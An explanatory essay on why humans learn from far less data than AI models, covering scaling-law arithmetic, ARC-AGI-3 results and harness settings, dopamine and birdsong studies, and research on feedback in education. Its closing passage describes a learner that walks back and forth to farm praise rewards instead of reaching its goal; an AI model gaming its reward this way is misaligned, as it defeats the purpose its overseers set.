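Knoche and Patel give different explanations of where human priors come from. Knoche attributes them mostly to childhood. Children encounter words along with sights, sounds and touch, so a child who hears "zebra" at the zoo only has to attach a label to something it can already pick out. He estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains.

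Patel estimates that the whole sensory stream amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far less than a frontier model's training text. His estimate differs from Knoche's because Knoche counts bits leaving the retina, about 12 million per second for both eyes, or three million tokens per second at his rate of four bits per token. A hundred billion tokens by age 18, which is within Patel's range, is only about 260 per waking second. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, so Knoche's figure surely overstates what a child can learn from, though by how much is unknown.

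Patel and Byrnes both make a better argument. People born blind miss nearly all of this data, since vision makes up perhaps 99% of it, yet they are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count for them, and signed conversation is language too, so the case of blind people is stronger. It shows that a person can do without a huge quantity of visual data, but not that a person could do without a body or the chance to act and find out what happens. Knoche's argument could still rest on those.

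Some people credit evolution instead, and treat billions of years of it as the human version of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each are only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution found good settings and training objectives for learning within a lifetime.

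That rules out inherited weights but not inherited assumptions such as "objects persist" and "things fall", which take up very little space. Tsividis and colleagues wrote such assumptions in by hand. Knoche accepts much the same limit on what the genome can carry, and most of the priors in his account come from experience anyway.

Patel's most serious objection is that models still need extensive teaching from experts to learn new skills after pretraining. If the trillions of tokens only bring a model to where evolution and childhood bring a person, it should then learn the next skill with little further teaching, as a person does. Someone with an education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But according to Patel, AI companies use at least hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents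 into polished Word files. The companies spend billions of dollars a year on such material.

This comparison is fairer than most because both learners bring a lot of prior knowledge to the new skill. The evidence is loose, though, because Patel relies on job listings and spending. Companies may buy thousands of examples to get a model from usually right to almost always right, or to cover every unusual case, which a new employee also takes years to learn. A controlled comparison would teach a person and a pretrained model the same new skill with the same lessons, and compare them at the same level of performance.

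Knoche also argues that developers have had little reason to use data efficiently, because text was abundant and they could improve models by adding more of it. He cites findings that training on the same data up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones. Training on those documents recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would bring. These methods are useful, but they reduce the text needed by a factor of a few, while the gap in words between models and humans is a factor of 100,000.

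### Would a bigger model need less data?

Brain size might explain more of the gap. Knoche puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 150 trillion, which is about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters (trainable weights) in Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so a model the size of a brain might learn from far less text.

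Patel answers that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less. The calculation rests on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

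E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited data.

Training compute grows roughly with model size times the amount of data (N × D). For a given compute budget, the best balance between size and data is where the size penalty is about 0.82 (0.28/0.34) times the data penalty.

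If the model were infinitely large, the size penalty would vanish, and the data penalty could rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returned to its original value. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, this happens when D is smaller by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. This factor does not depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for any budget. With the corrected exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, the factor is about 7.

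A model that trained on 40 trillion tokens would therefore still need almost 5 trillion, about 24,000 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The weakest part of Patel's calculation is its assumption that the model starts with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train smaller models on more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the balanced amount of data for its size, the same formula gives about a 29-fold saving, and at a hundred times the balanced amount it gives about a 140-fold saving. This substantially helps Knoche's case, but it still leaves a gap of more than a thousandfold. The formula also describes only models of one kind, trained in one way. Patel infers that people are on a different curve, which seems right, but the calculation can't identify the cause, which could be better priors or a better algorithm.

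Model size matters more in self-driving, where the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. With a model that small, the size penalty is the main limitation, and no amount of driving can remove it. Knoche relies on this explanation because Waymo and Tesla already train inside learned simulators, so a missing world model can't be the reason they need so many miles. He gives about 60% odds that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has tried this, so his estimate is more a prediction from the prior-knowledge view than evidence for it.

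### Learning within a session

All of these comparisons concern training, which changes a model's weights. A model can also learn without changing its weights, by using what it has seen earlier in the same session. For example, it can read the manual for an unfamiliar program once and then use the program correctly. The gap with humans in this kind of learning has closed quickly, at least on one kind of puzzle.

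*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games built to test this. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers allowed only basic notions such as objects, geometry, simple physics and other agents, and left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things. In effect, they tried to remove the cultural knowledge that Dubey and colleagues had hidden from their players, while keeping the games solvable for people.

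The foundation scores models by how many actions they take. For each level, it takes the median number of actions among players who finished, divides it by the model's number, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions, a model that took 20 would get 25%, and one that took 100 would get 1%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count as zero, and the bonus for beating the human number is capped. To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

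Squaring makes the scores exaggerate differences in efficiency. A model that finishes every level with five times as many actions as a person scores about 4%, so going from 4% to 100% takes only a fivefold gain in efficiency. A score below 1% means that the model made almost no progress. In a five-level game, finishing only the first level at the slowest permitted pace earns about 0.3%.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't represent an ordinary person's performance. The ARC Prize Foundation had about ten members of the public try each game once, and kept the games that at least two people completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game that all 10 players solved and another that only 2 of 14 solved. Using the released logs, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester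 would score 48% on the public games.

OpenAI focused mainly on how much a model could remember between moves. In the standard setup, which gives every company's model the same plain interface, the software discards the model's private reasoning after each move. Only the visible reply carries over, and the model can use it for notes. In the version OpenAI examined, the software also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's own setup keeps the private reasoning and summarizes a long history. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

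ARC Prize now reports both setups. The table gives scores on 55 semi-private games, which developers cannot download. The standard scores for the three newest models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* page doesn't label its setups, but its figures for these models match the scores from the provider's setup wherever both are known.

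| Model | Released or tested, 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Between the first two rows, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different setups. With the standard setup for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is almost as striking. Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts that providers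 may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard setup makes sense for comparing companies, but the provider's setup is closer for a comparison with people, because a person remembers why they made the last move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the provider's setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

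This metric doesn't count thinking, so Byrnes's complaint about imagined attempts applies here too. The thinking is reflected in the cost of the 99.9% run, which was about $19,000, or $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

The models seem to use that thinking to build world models. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made the world model explicit with software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran the low-scoring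 games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

Smaller systems can also score well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open Qwen model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, which used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried as many as it could, scored 12.6%. The games were different, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the later agent starts with a language model's knowledge and can reason about what it sees.

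The prior-knowledge view predicts this result, since it holds that a model with enough prior knowledge can learn a new game from as few actions as a person. The result does little to answer Patel, whose complaint is about how much data the model needed to acquire that knowledge. Some of that data may also have closely resembled the test. The foundation believes that frontier models trained heavily on tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt never said which colour each number stood for. ARC-AGI-3's private games differ more from the public ones, to make this kind of training less useful, but developers can still generate and train on any number of similar games.

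## How people and animals judge their own performance

Sutskever attributes the human advantage to people's running judgement of how well they are doing. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have recorded signals in animals that look like such a judgement, first in tasks with rewards and later in tasks without any. There is strong evidence that these signals exist and guide learning, but much less evidence that they let people learn from fewer attempts.

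### A teaching signal in the brain

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons change with experience. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explains recordings from these neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey has to touch a lever after a small light comes on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fire a short burst just after the juice arrives. After several days, the burst follows the light instead, and the juice causes no response. If the monkey then makes a mistake and gets no juice, the neurons fall almost silent when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

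The neurons therefore seem to respond to the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the reward it got. Sutton and Barto had already brought a learning method with the same property into psychology in the early 1980s. It is called temporal-difference learning, and at each moment it computes an error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the value function's estimate at that time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means that things are going better than the learner predicted. The learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one by adding αδ(t), where α is the learning rate.

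Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The learner keeps one estimate for when the light is on and another for when its hand is on the lever, and both start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the learner expects nothing before it. The table gives the error at each event.

| Trial | Light comes on | Hand reaches lever | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
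| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the estimate for the lever rises to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the lever raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. This increase raises the estimate for the light to 0.25, so the light itself produces an error on the third trial. The last two rows match the recordings from trained monkeys.

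In every trial with juice, the errors add up to 1. The learning signal arrives earlier and closer to the action that earned the juice, which makes credit assignment easier. The learner gets no extra reward or outside information.

The dopamine signal is dense and depends on the animal's own predictions, but it is still a scalar. According to Schultz and colleagues, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons respond, and they do so in much the same way, without distinguishing a piece of apple from a drop of juice. Their connections carry the same error to many brain areas at once. A burst can indicate that the present moment is better than expected, but not which movement was right.

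The theory also explains why animals sometimes learn nothing from a perfectly reliable cue. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food will ignore a sound later added to the light, because the food is no surprise and the prediction error is zero. Other evidence suggests that dopamine affects learning rather than merely accompanying it. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine neurons electrically, and animals learn to press a bar for food more slowly when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. The theory doesn't fit the evidence perfectly, though. Dopamine neurons also respond to new things the first few times an animal encounters them, and the model requires the brain to track the time since the light came on, by some unknown means.

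### Songbirds that correct themselves

Unlike those monkeys and rats, which worked for juice or food, a young male zebra finch gets no such reward for practising its song. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes how the finch first memorizes an adult male's song and later practises on its own, using the memory as a guide.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues made finches hear mistakes they had not made. They recorded 125 neurons in the midbrain of 26 singing birds. About 44% of the time that a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of other sound over it, as loud as normal song.

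Seventeen of the neurons reacted. Their firing rate fell by 75% on average, starting about 58 milliseconds after the distortion began. When the syllable was not distorted, the same neurons briefly fired 77% faster. The 17 included 13 of the 14 neurons that the researchers could trace to Area X, a region that finches need for learning song.

The rise in firing after a clean syllable is more revealing than the fall after a distorted one, because a clean syllable is better than expected only if the bird has come to expect distortion. The researchers tested this in ten birds by distorting one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% after a clean version of the often-distorted syllable, but by only 22% after a clean version of the other. This is the pattern a prediction error should produce. The falls after distorted syllables were similar for both.

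The neurons' response to distortion depended on the bird trying to sing. When Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings of a bird's own song while it was silent, the neurons responded no differently to distorted and clean versions, so a simple dislike of the noise does not seem to explain the response. Birds could also learn from the distortions. When the computer distorted only the low-pitched or only the high-pitched versions of a syllable, four birds shifted their pitch away from the distorted versions.

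These birds already had a finished song, but Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues in Gadagkar's laboratory followed six young finches for 40 days while they were still learning theirs, as Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes in *Songbirds Highlight Dopamine's Role in Learning*. Dopamine in Area X surged when a bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version, and dropped when the syllable was further away. Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) adds that the song then shifted towards the versions that came with higher dopamine. The signal also depended on a series of past attempts, much like a learned expectation.

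Measuring a young finch's progress against its own adult song is somewhat circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever the bird has just sung, the adult song will resemble the renditions that came with more dopamine, whatever caused the increase. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence that dopamine shapes the song than of what the bird compares its song with. But young finches eventually copy their fathers, so the comparison must involve the father's song in some way.

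Other studies have interfered with the dopamine signal directly. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, found that finches need both dopamine and another chemical, acetylcholine, to learn their song, but only dopamine tracks how well they sing. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that the dopamine signal moves from later parts of the song towards its start as the song matures, much as the monkeys' burst moved from the juice to the light. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of each song, the songs of adult birds gradually deteriorated. Such experiments can be hard to interpret because dopamine affects more than learning. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (2019) found that Bengalese finches with less dopamine were worse at correcting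 pitch errors they heard in their own song, but it also suggests that dopamine may affect how much effort they make.

A learner that can judge every one of its attempts may still need a huge number of them, as finches do. Kasdin's birds sang thousands of syllables a day. One bird in the 2016 experiment sang its target syllable 49,716 times in 23 days, a rate that would give about 86,000 times in 40 days. The bird's own judgement lets it practise without a teacher, but it first needs a good example to remember.

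### Confidence in place of feedback

People can also improve without feedback on their answers. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, tested whether confidence takes the place of a reward. Their 29 participants, all women, saw a faint striped patch for a tenth of a second and had to judge which way its stripes tilted from a reference line. They rated their confidence before answering and never found out whether they were right.

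They still improved during the training session, and the contrast they needed to answer about 80% of trials correctly fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. Some of the improvement remained ten weeks later, but it did not carry over to patches around a reference line they hadn't trained on.

The researchers explained this with a model that keeps a running average of confidence and learns from the difference between current confidence and that average. If someone's usual confidence is 0.6 and they feel 0.8 sure about a patch, the confidence prediction error is +0.2, and the model strengthens the connections that led to that judgement. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, rose and fell with this error, as it does with errors in predicting rewards such as money or juice.

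Participants with a stronger signal tended to improve more, which fits the idea that people learn from their own confidence but doesn't establish it. The correlation was 0.40 on the left side of the brain, which would account for about 16% of the variation in improvement, and only 0.27 on the right, which could be chance. The scans measured blood flow rather than dopamine, and Guggenmos and colleagues don't know whether the signal would appear if participants weren't asked to rate their confidence.

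Confidence can also rise when accuracy doesn't. In an experiment reported in *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022), 64 people learned how much money different symbols were worth by choosing between pairs of them. Each of the 11 blocks used five new symbols. After some choices with feedback, participants made 5 to 15 choices without it, then got feedback again. They knew that the hidden rewards still counted towards their payment. While feedback was withheld, participants grew more confident in their choices but no more accurate.

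The model that fitted best updates the value v of the symbol a person has just chosen:

v ← v + γ(c − c̄)

Here c is the person's confidence in this choice, c̄ is the running average of their confidence, and γ sets how strongly confidence affects value (it isn't a discount factor). A confident choice raises the symbol's value, which makes the next choice of it more confident and raises its value again. People who adjusted more strongly to rewards also adjusted more strongly to their own confidence (correlation 0.52), which suggests that both kinds of learning share some mechanisms.

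Ptasczynski and colleagues are rightly cautious about this model. Two rival models made very similar predictions about behaviour. The winning model also predicted a slight gain in accuracy, of at most about one percentage point over ten choices, which the data didn't show. Participants' ratings of the better and worse symbols were not significantly further apart after the gap than before it.

The two experiments probably had different results because confidence was based on different information in each. In the visual task, each patch gave participants new evidence, and they were more accurate when they felt surer. In the symbol task, participants got no new evidence during the gap. Their confidence came from the same value estimates that it then changed, so a person who wrongly preferred a symbol would only come to prefer it more. A finch is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes in this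 way, because it can compare each attempt with a memory that the attempt did not create. Using a language model's confidence as its reward can also reinforce the model's mistakes.

*Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (2018) found that people who are better at telling when they are right learn more without feedback. Outside feedback still usually helps. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (2024) cites evidence that people learn faster when told whether they were correct, even on tasks where they would have improved without feedback.

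### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever's suggestion that emotions are part of the human value function goes well beyond these experiments. He told Patel he had read about a man who stopped feeling emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate, could solve small puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

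Sutskever inferred that emotions adjust the human value function in some important way that evolution built in. He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, but they can also mislead people. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide where food is plentiful. Sutskever told Patel it was possible, but not certain, that a model could pick up something equivalent from pretraining.

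He didn't name the patient, but the story closely resembles that of Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Damasio, too, concluded that people need emotion to decide well.

The case suggests a missing value function because someone who can list the advantages of every pair of socks, but has no sense of which pair is better overall, has no reason to stop deliberating. But a value function also provides errors to learn from, and the case only shows a problem with choosing. It would support Sutskever's explanation of the gap in sample efficiency only if such patients also needed far more practice than other people to learn something like driving, and Sutskever cites no evidence that they do.

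The injury may also have damaged more than emotion. Damasio's group supported its view with a gambling game in which the decks that pay best at first eventually lose money. Patients with damage similar to Elliot's tend to stick with those decks. In 2005, however, the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start, and such patients then did about as well as healthy people. In the original game, they may therefore have had trouble abandoning a first impression, which is a narrower problem than lacking any emotional sense of value.

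Another difficulty is that a value function returns a single number, while emotions carry more information. Fear and boredom are both unpleasant, but fear makes people back away from something and boredom makes them look for something new. If emotions help people learn quickly, some of the help may come from this extra information. Emotions would then count as rich feedback, and their role in learning would support Karpathy's complaint about scalar rewards as much as Sutskever's emphasis on value functions.

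Byrnes has a more detailed theory, in which the brain continually scores its own thoughts. The cortex proposes a thought, which can be a plan, a memory or an idea about what is going on. Other circuits learn to predict how the mostly innate parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, would react to it. These parts handle things like pain and hunger. The predictions add up to a score that Byrnes calls valence. If the valence is high, the thought stays and can lead to action; otherwise another thought replaces it. When real food or real pain arrives, the innate parts react, and the circuits correct their predictions much as in temporal-difference learning.

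Someone deciding whether to go for a run might imagine the cold rain and drop the idea, then imagine a hot shower afterwards and put on their shoes. On Byrnes's account, they have evaluated two plans before starting to run. People can therefore evaluate their plans all the time, even when outside rewards are rare. This would help explain how people learn so much from a few real attempts, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more efficient by Byrnes's count, which includes imagined attempts.

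The theory can explain how a person judges a plan that nobody has ever rewarded. But it is weak evidence about the gap in sample efficiency between reward-based learning and human learning, because the dopamine recordings fit simpler theories equally well.

### Memory and habit

Most of these accounts borrow from reinforcement learning the idea that people gradually raise or lower the value they assign to an action according to its results. Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, has evidence that people often don't do this even when the task is to learn from rewards.

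She used a task that she and Michael Frank introduced in 2012. Participants see one picture at a time, such as a cat or an elephant, and press one of three keys. They then learn only whether the key was correct. Each picture has one correct key, which stays the same, and each picture appears 10 to 15 times in a block. A block has two to six pictures.

A person with a perfect memory would make at most two mistakes per picture, because after two wrong keys only one is left. People come close to this with two or three pictures, but with six they improve gradually. In 2012, Collins and Frank explained the results from 79 participants as a mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning. Working memory learns immediately but holds only a few things for a short time. Reinforcement learning is slower, and people rely on it more when there are too many pictures to remember.

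Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested the second half of that explanation by examining people's mistakes. Suppose the correct key for the cat is B, and someone has already pressed A three times and C once. If "incorrect" lowers a key's value, their next mistake should more often be C than A. With few pictures, people did avoid the mistake they had made more often. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six-picture blocks. In two datasets, people in large blocks even favoured their more frequent mistake late in learning.

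All the models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning predicted that people would keep avoiding their more frequent mistakes. A model that combined working memory with habit instead fitted better. Habit strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether or not the key was correct.

A learner with only that habit would perform at chance. But if working memory leads someone to press the right key 60% of the time, the habit of pressing that key grows faster than the habit of pressing either wrong one, and soon habit also makes the right key more likely. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, this behaviour looked much like reinforcement learning. That could explain why many earlier experiments, which offered only two choices, seemed to show reinforcement learning.

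The result held across seven datasets with 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. In one dataset, with 34 people, the correct key earned a positive result only 77% or 92% of the time. Gradual averaging is more useful when feedback is unreliable, but the mixture of memory and habit still fitted the data best.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a task where people repeatedly chose among four options and earned 1 to 100 points each time. The researchers had an AI system search for programs that predict people's choices. The best program could simply replace the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, although it seemed at first to adjust that value gradually. Some incremental learning remained, because the values of the other options drifted gradually towards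 the average of recent rewards.

Collins leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning may make a small contribution. A model that combines it with memory and habit fits her data less well than a model with memory and habit alone, but it can reproduce the pattern of mistakes. A version of reinforcement learning that she didn't test might also fit, and other tasks might show its contribution more clearly.

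Her findings also have to be reconciled with the evidence on dopamine. She suggests that the brain may compute reward errors in the usual way, but that they have little effect on behaviour in short experiments like these. Alternatively, the same circuits may work on the contents of memory and reasoning, which would make the brain's reinforcement learning more deliberate than the textbook version. She also considers whether what looks like working memory here is actually the dopamine system's learning, but thinks this unlikely. When people are tested later, after working memory has faded, their choices reflect the slow process.

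Karpathy's claim that people hardly use reinforcement learning outside motor skills therefore has some experimental support. The finch results are consistent with his claim, because singing is a motor skill. But Collins's participants were learning from very simple rewards, and remembering which key worked and pressing it again still counts as reinforcement learning under Silver and Sutton's broad definition. The experiments call into question the narrower idea that people learn by making actions a little more or less likely after each result.

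Memory may help explain why people need so few attempts. Someone who remembers "B for the cat" needs only one positive result, while a learner that only makes B slightly more likely each time needs many. Both receive the same scalar reward, so the limited information in that reward can't fully explain the difference. Participants had this advantage only when they had few pictures to remember. With six, they learned slowly, and some kept repeating their mistakes.

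## What informative feedback adds for human learners

A teacher can tell a pupil only that an answer is wrong, or can also explain why. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 994 results from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants. They could sort about a third of the results by how much information the feedback contained.

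| Feedback | What the learner gets | Results | Effect size (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information about the task | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | Typically "right" or "wrong", and the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | The same, plus help with how to work on the task or monitor one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

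The table counts results because one study can contribute several, and the researchers don't report the number of studies for each kind of feedback. The effect size d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If a class without feedback averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.24 means a class with feedback would average about 62, and 0.99 means about 70.

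The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. The kinds of feedback were tested in separate studies, on different subjects and age groups, so something other than the information may explain part of the difference. The average effect was 0.63 in studies that only compared pupils before and after feedback and 0.42 in those with a control group, probably because some pupils would have improved anyway. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations. Half of the results date from 1985 or earlier. A few were absurdly large, including an effect of 11.98 listed in an earlier review of music as a reward. Wisniewski and colleagues removed 35 extreme results, which lowered the overall average from 0.55 to 0.48.

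Their corrective category also combines being told whether an answer is right with being shown the correct answer. The difference matters here because a pass-or-fail reward in RLVR resembles only the first. *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (2015), a smaller meta-analysis of 40 studies, separates the two. Its average effect was 0.05 for learning only whether an answer was right, 0.32 for seeing the correct answer, and 0.49 for richer feedback such as an explanation.

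### The same exercises with different feedback

A randomized trial avoids comparing unlike studies. In *Feedback complexities interact with prior knowledge*, Töllner, Kuhl and Besser (2026) gave 190 German seventh-graders the same 26 exercises in adding fractions. One group got no feedback, and another learned only whether each answer was right. After a wrong answer, a third group also saw the steps for adding the fractions, and the fourth saw pictures that explained why those steps work. All the students then took a 20-question multiple-choice test.

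The last two columns below give the score the researchers' statistical model predicts for a pupil who got 0 or 6 questions right on a similar test a week earlier. The average on that test was about 6.

| Feedback | Average before | Average after | Predicted, if 0 before | Predicted, if 6 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Right or wrong | 6.4 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Steps explained | 4.9 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
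| Reasons explained | 6.9 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

A typical pupil gained less than one point more from explanations than from being told only "right" or "wrong", but an explanation of the reasons added three and a half points for a pupil who started from zero. None of the differences between the three kinds of feedback was statistically significant, but the trial fell short of the 328 pupils the researchers wanted and was too small to be conclusive.

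These pupils had studied fractions the year before. Being told that an answer was wrong may have been enough for many of them to recall a method they half remembered, much as a few bits of reward can bring out a method that a language model learned in pretraining. It would help less if a pupil had no method to recall. Like the other two feedback groups, the right-or-wrong group could also try again after a mistake and saw the correct solution after a second one, so its pupils received more than right-or-wrong feedback.

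Even a trial like this doesn't measure sample efficiency, because every group did the same number of exercises. The gains don't provide a reliable estimate either. The group without feedback gained 0.26 points from 26 exercises, which could easily be chance. At that rate, it would need about 520 exercises, 20 times as many, to match the 5.2 points that the right-or-wrong group gained, but without feedback these pupils might never catch up. For the same reason, an effect size of 0.99 doesn't mean that people learn four times as fast as with an effect size of 0.24. To measure sample efficiency, researchers would have to let every group practise until it reached, say, 15 correct answers out of 20, and count the exercises.

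### When feedback does harm

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the management scholars Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi analysed 131 studies with over 12,000 participants. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

Kluger and DeNisi explain the effects of feedback by where it directs people's attention. A coach who tells a swimmer "your elbow is dropping" directs attention to the details of the stroke. "You're two seconds off your target" directs it to the task as a whole and how hard the swimmer is trying. "You're the slowest in the squad" directs it to how the swimmer sees themselves. They found that feedback helps less as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. This would explain why even lengthy praise for being clever teaches so little. They called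 their theory preliminary, and found that the pattern also depends on features of the task that they couldn't yet explain.

Wisniewski and colleagues found fewer harmful effects (17%), perhaps because they left out studies from outside education. Effects on motivation were negative somewhat more often (21%), and 86% of the interventions behind those negative effects were rewards or punishments with little information. People can also ignore good feedback. Töllner and colleagues cite research in which many learners read their feedback and did nothing with it.

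A policy gradient update doesn't cause this kind of harm. A low reward can push a model's weights in an unhelpful direction, but it doesn't cause the distraction from the task that feedback can cause in people.

### Rewards as messages

The effect of praise and criticism also depends on what the learner thinks the teacher means. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which learners who believed that a teacher knew their ability responded badly to praise and well to criticism. Praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little. A scalar reward of +1, by contrast, has the same meaning whichever teacher gives it.

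Ho and colleagues tested whether people who give rewards expect learners to interpret them or to collect them. In their task, a virtual dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and should reach a house in the top-right corner by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog should avoid. After each step, the human teacher chooses a response on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

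Suppose the teacher praises each step along the path (+0.5), gives treats for entering the house (+1), and does nothing when the dog steps back. A dog that takes each reward to mean "that was the right move" soon learns the way. But if the dog wants as much reward as possible, it will walk back and forth on the path, which earns another 0.5 every two steps, because going straight home earns 2.5 and ends the day. If it doesn't know when the day will end, it has no reason to go in.

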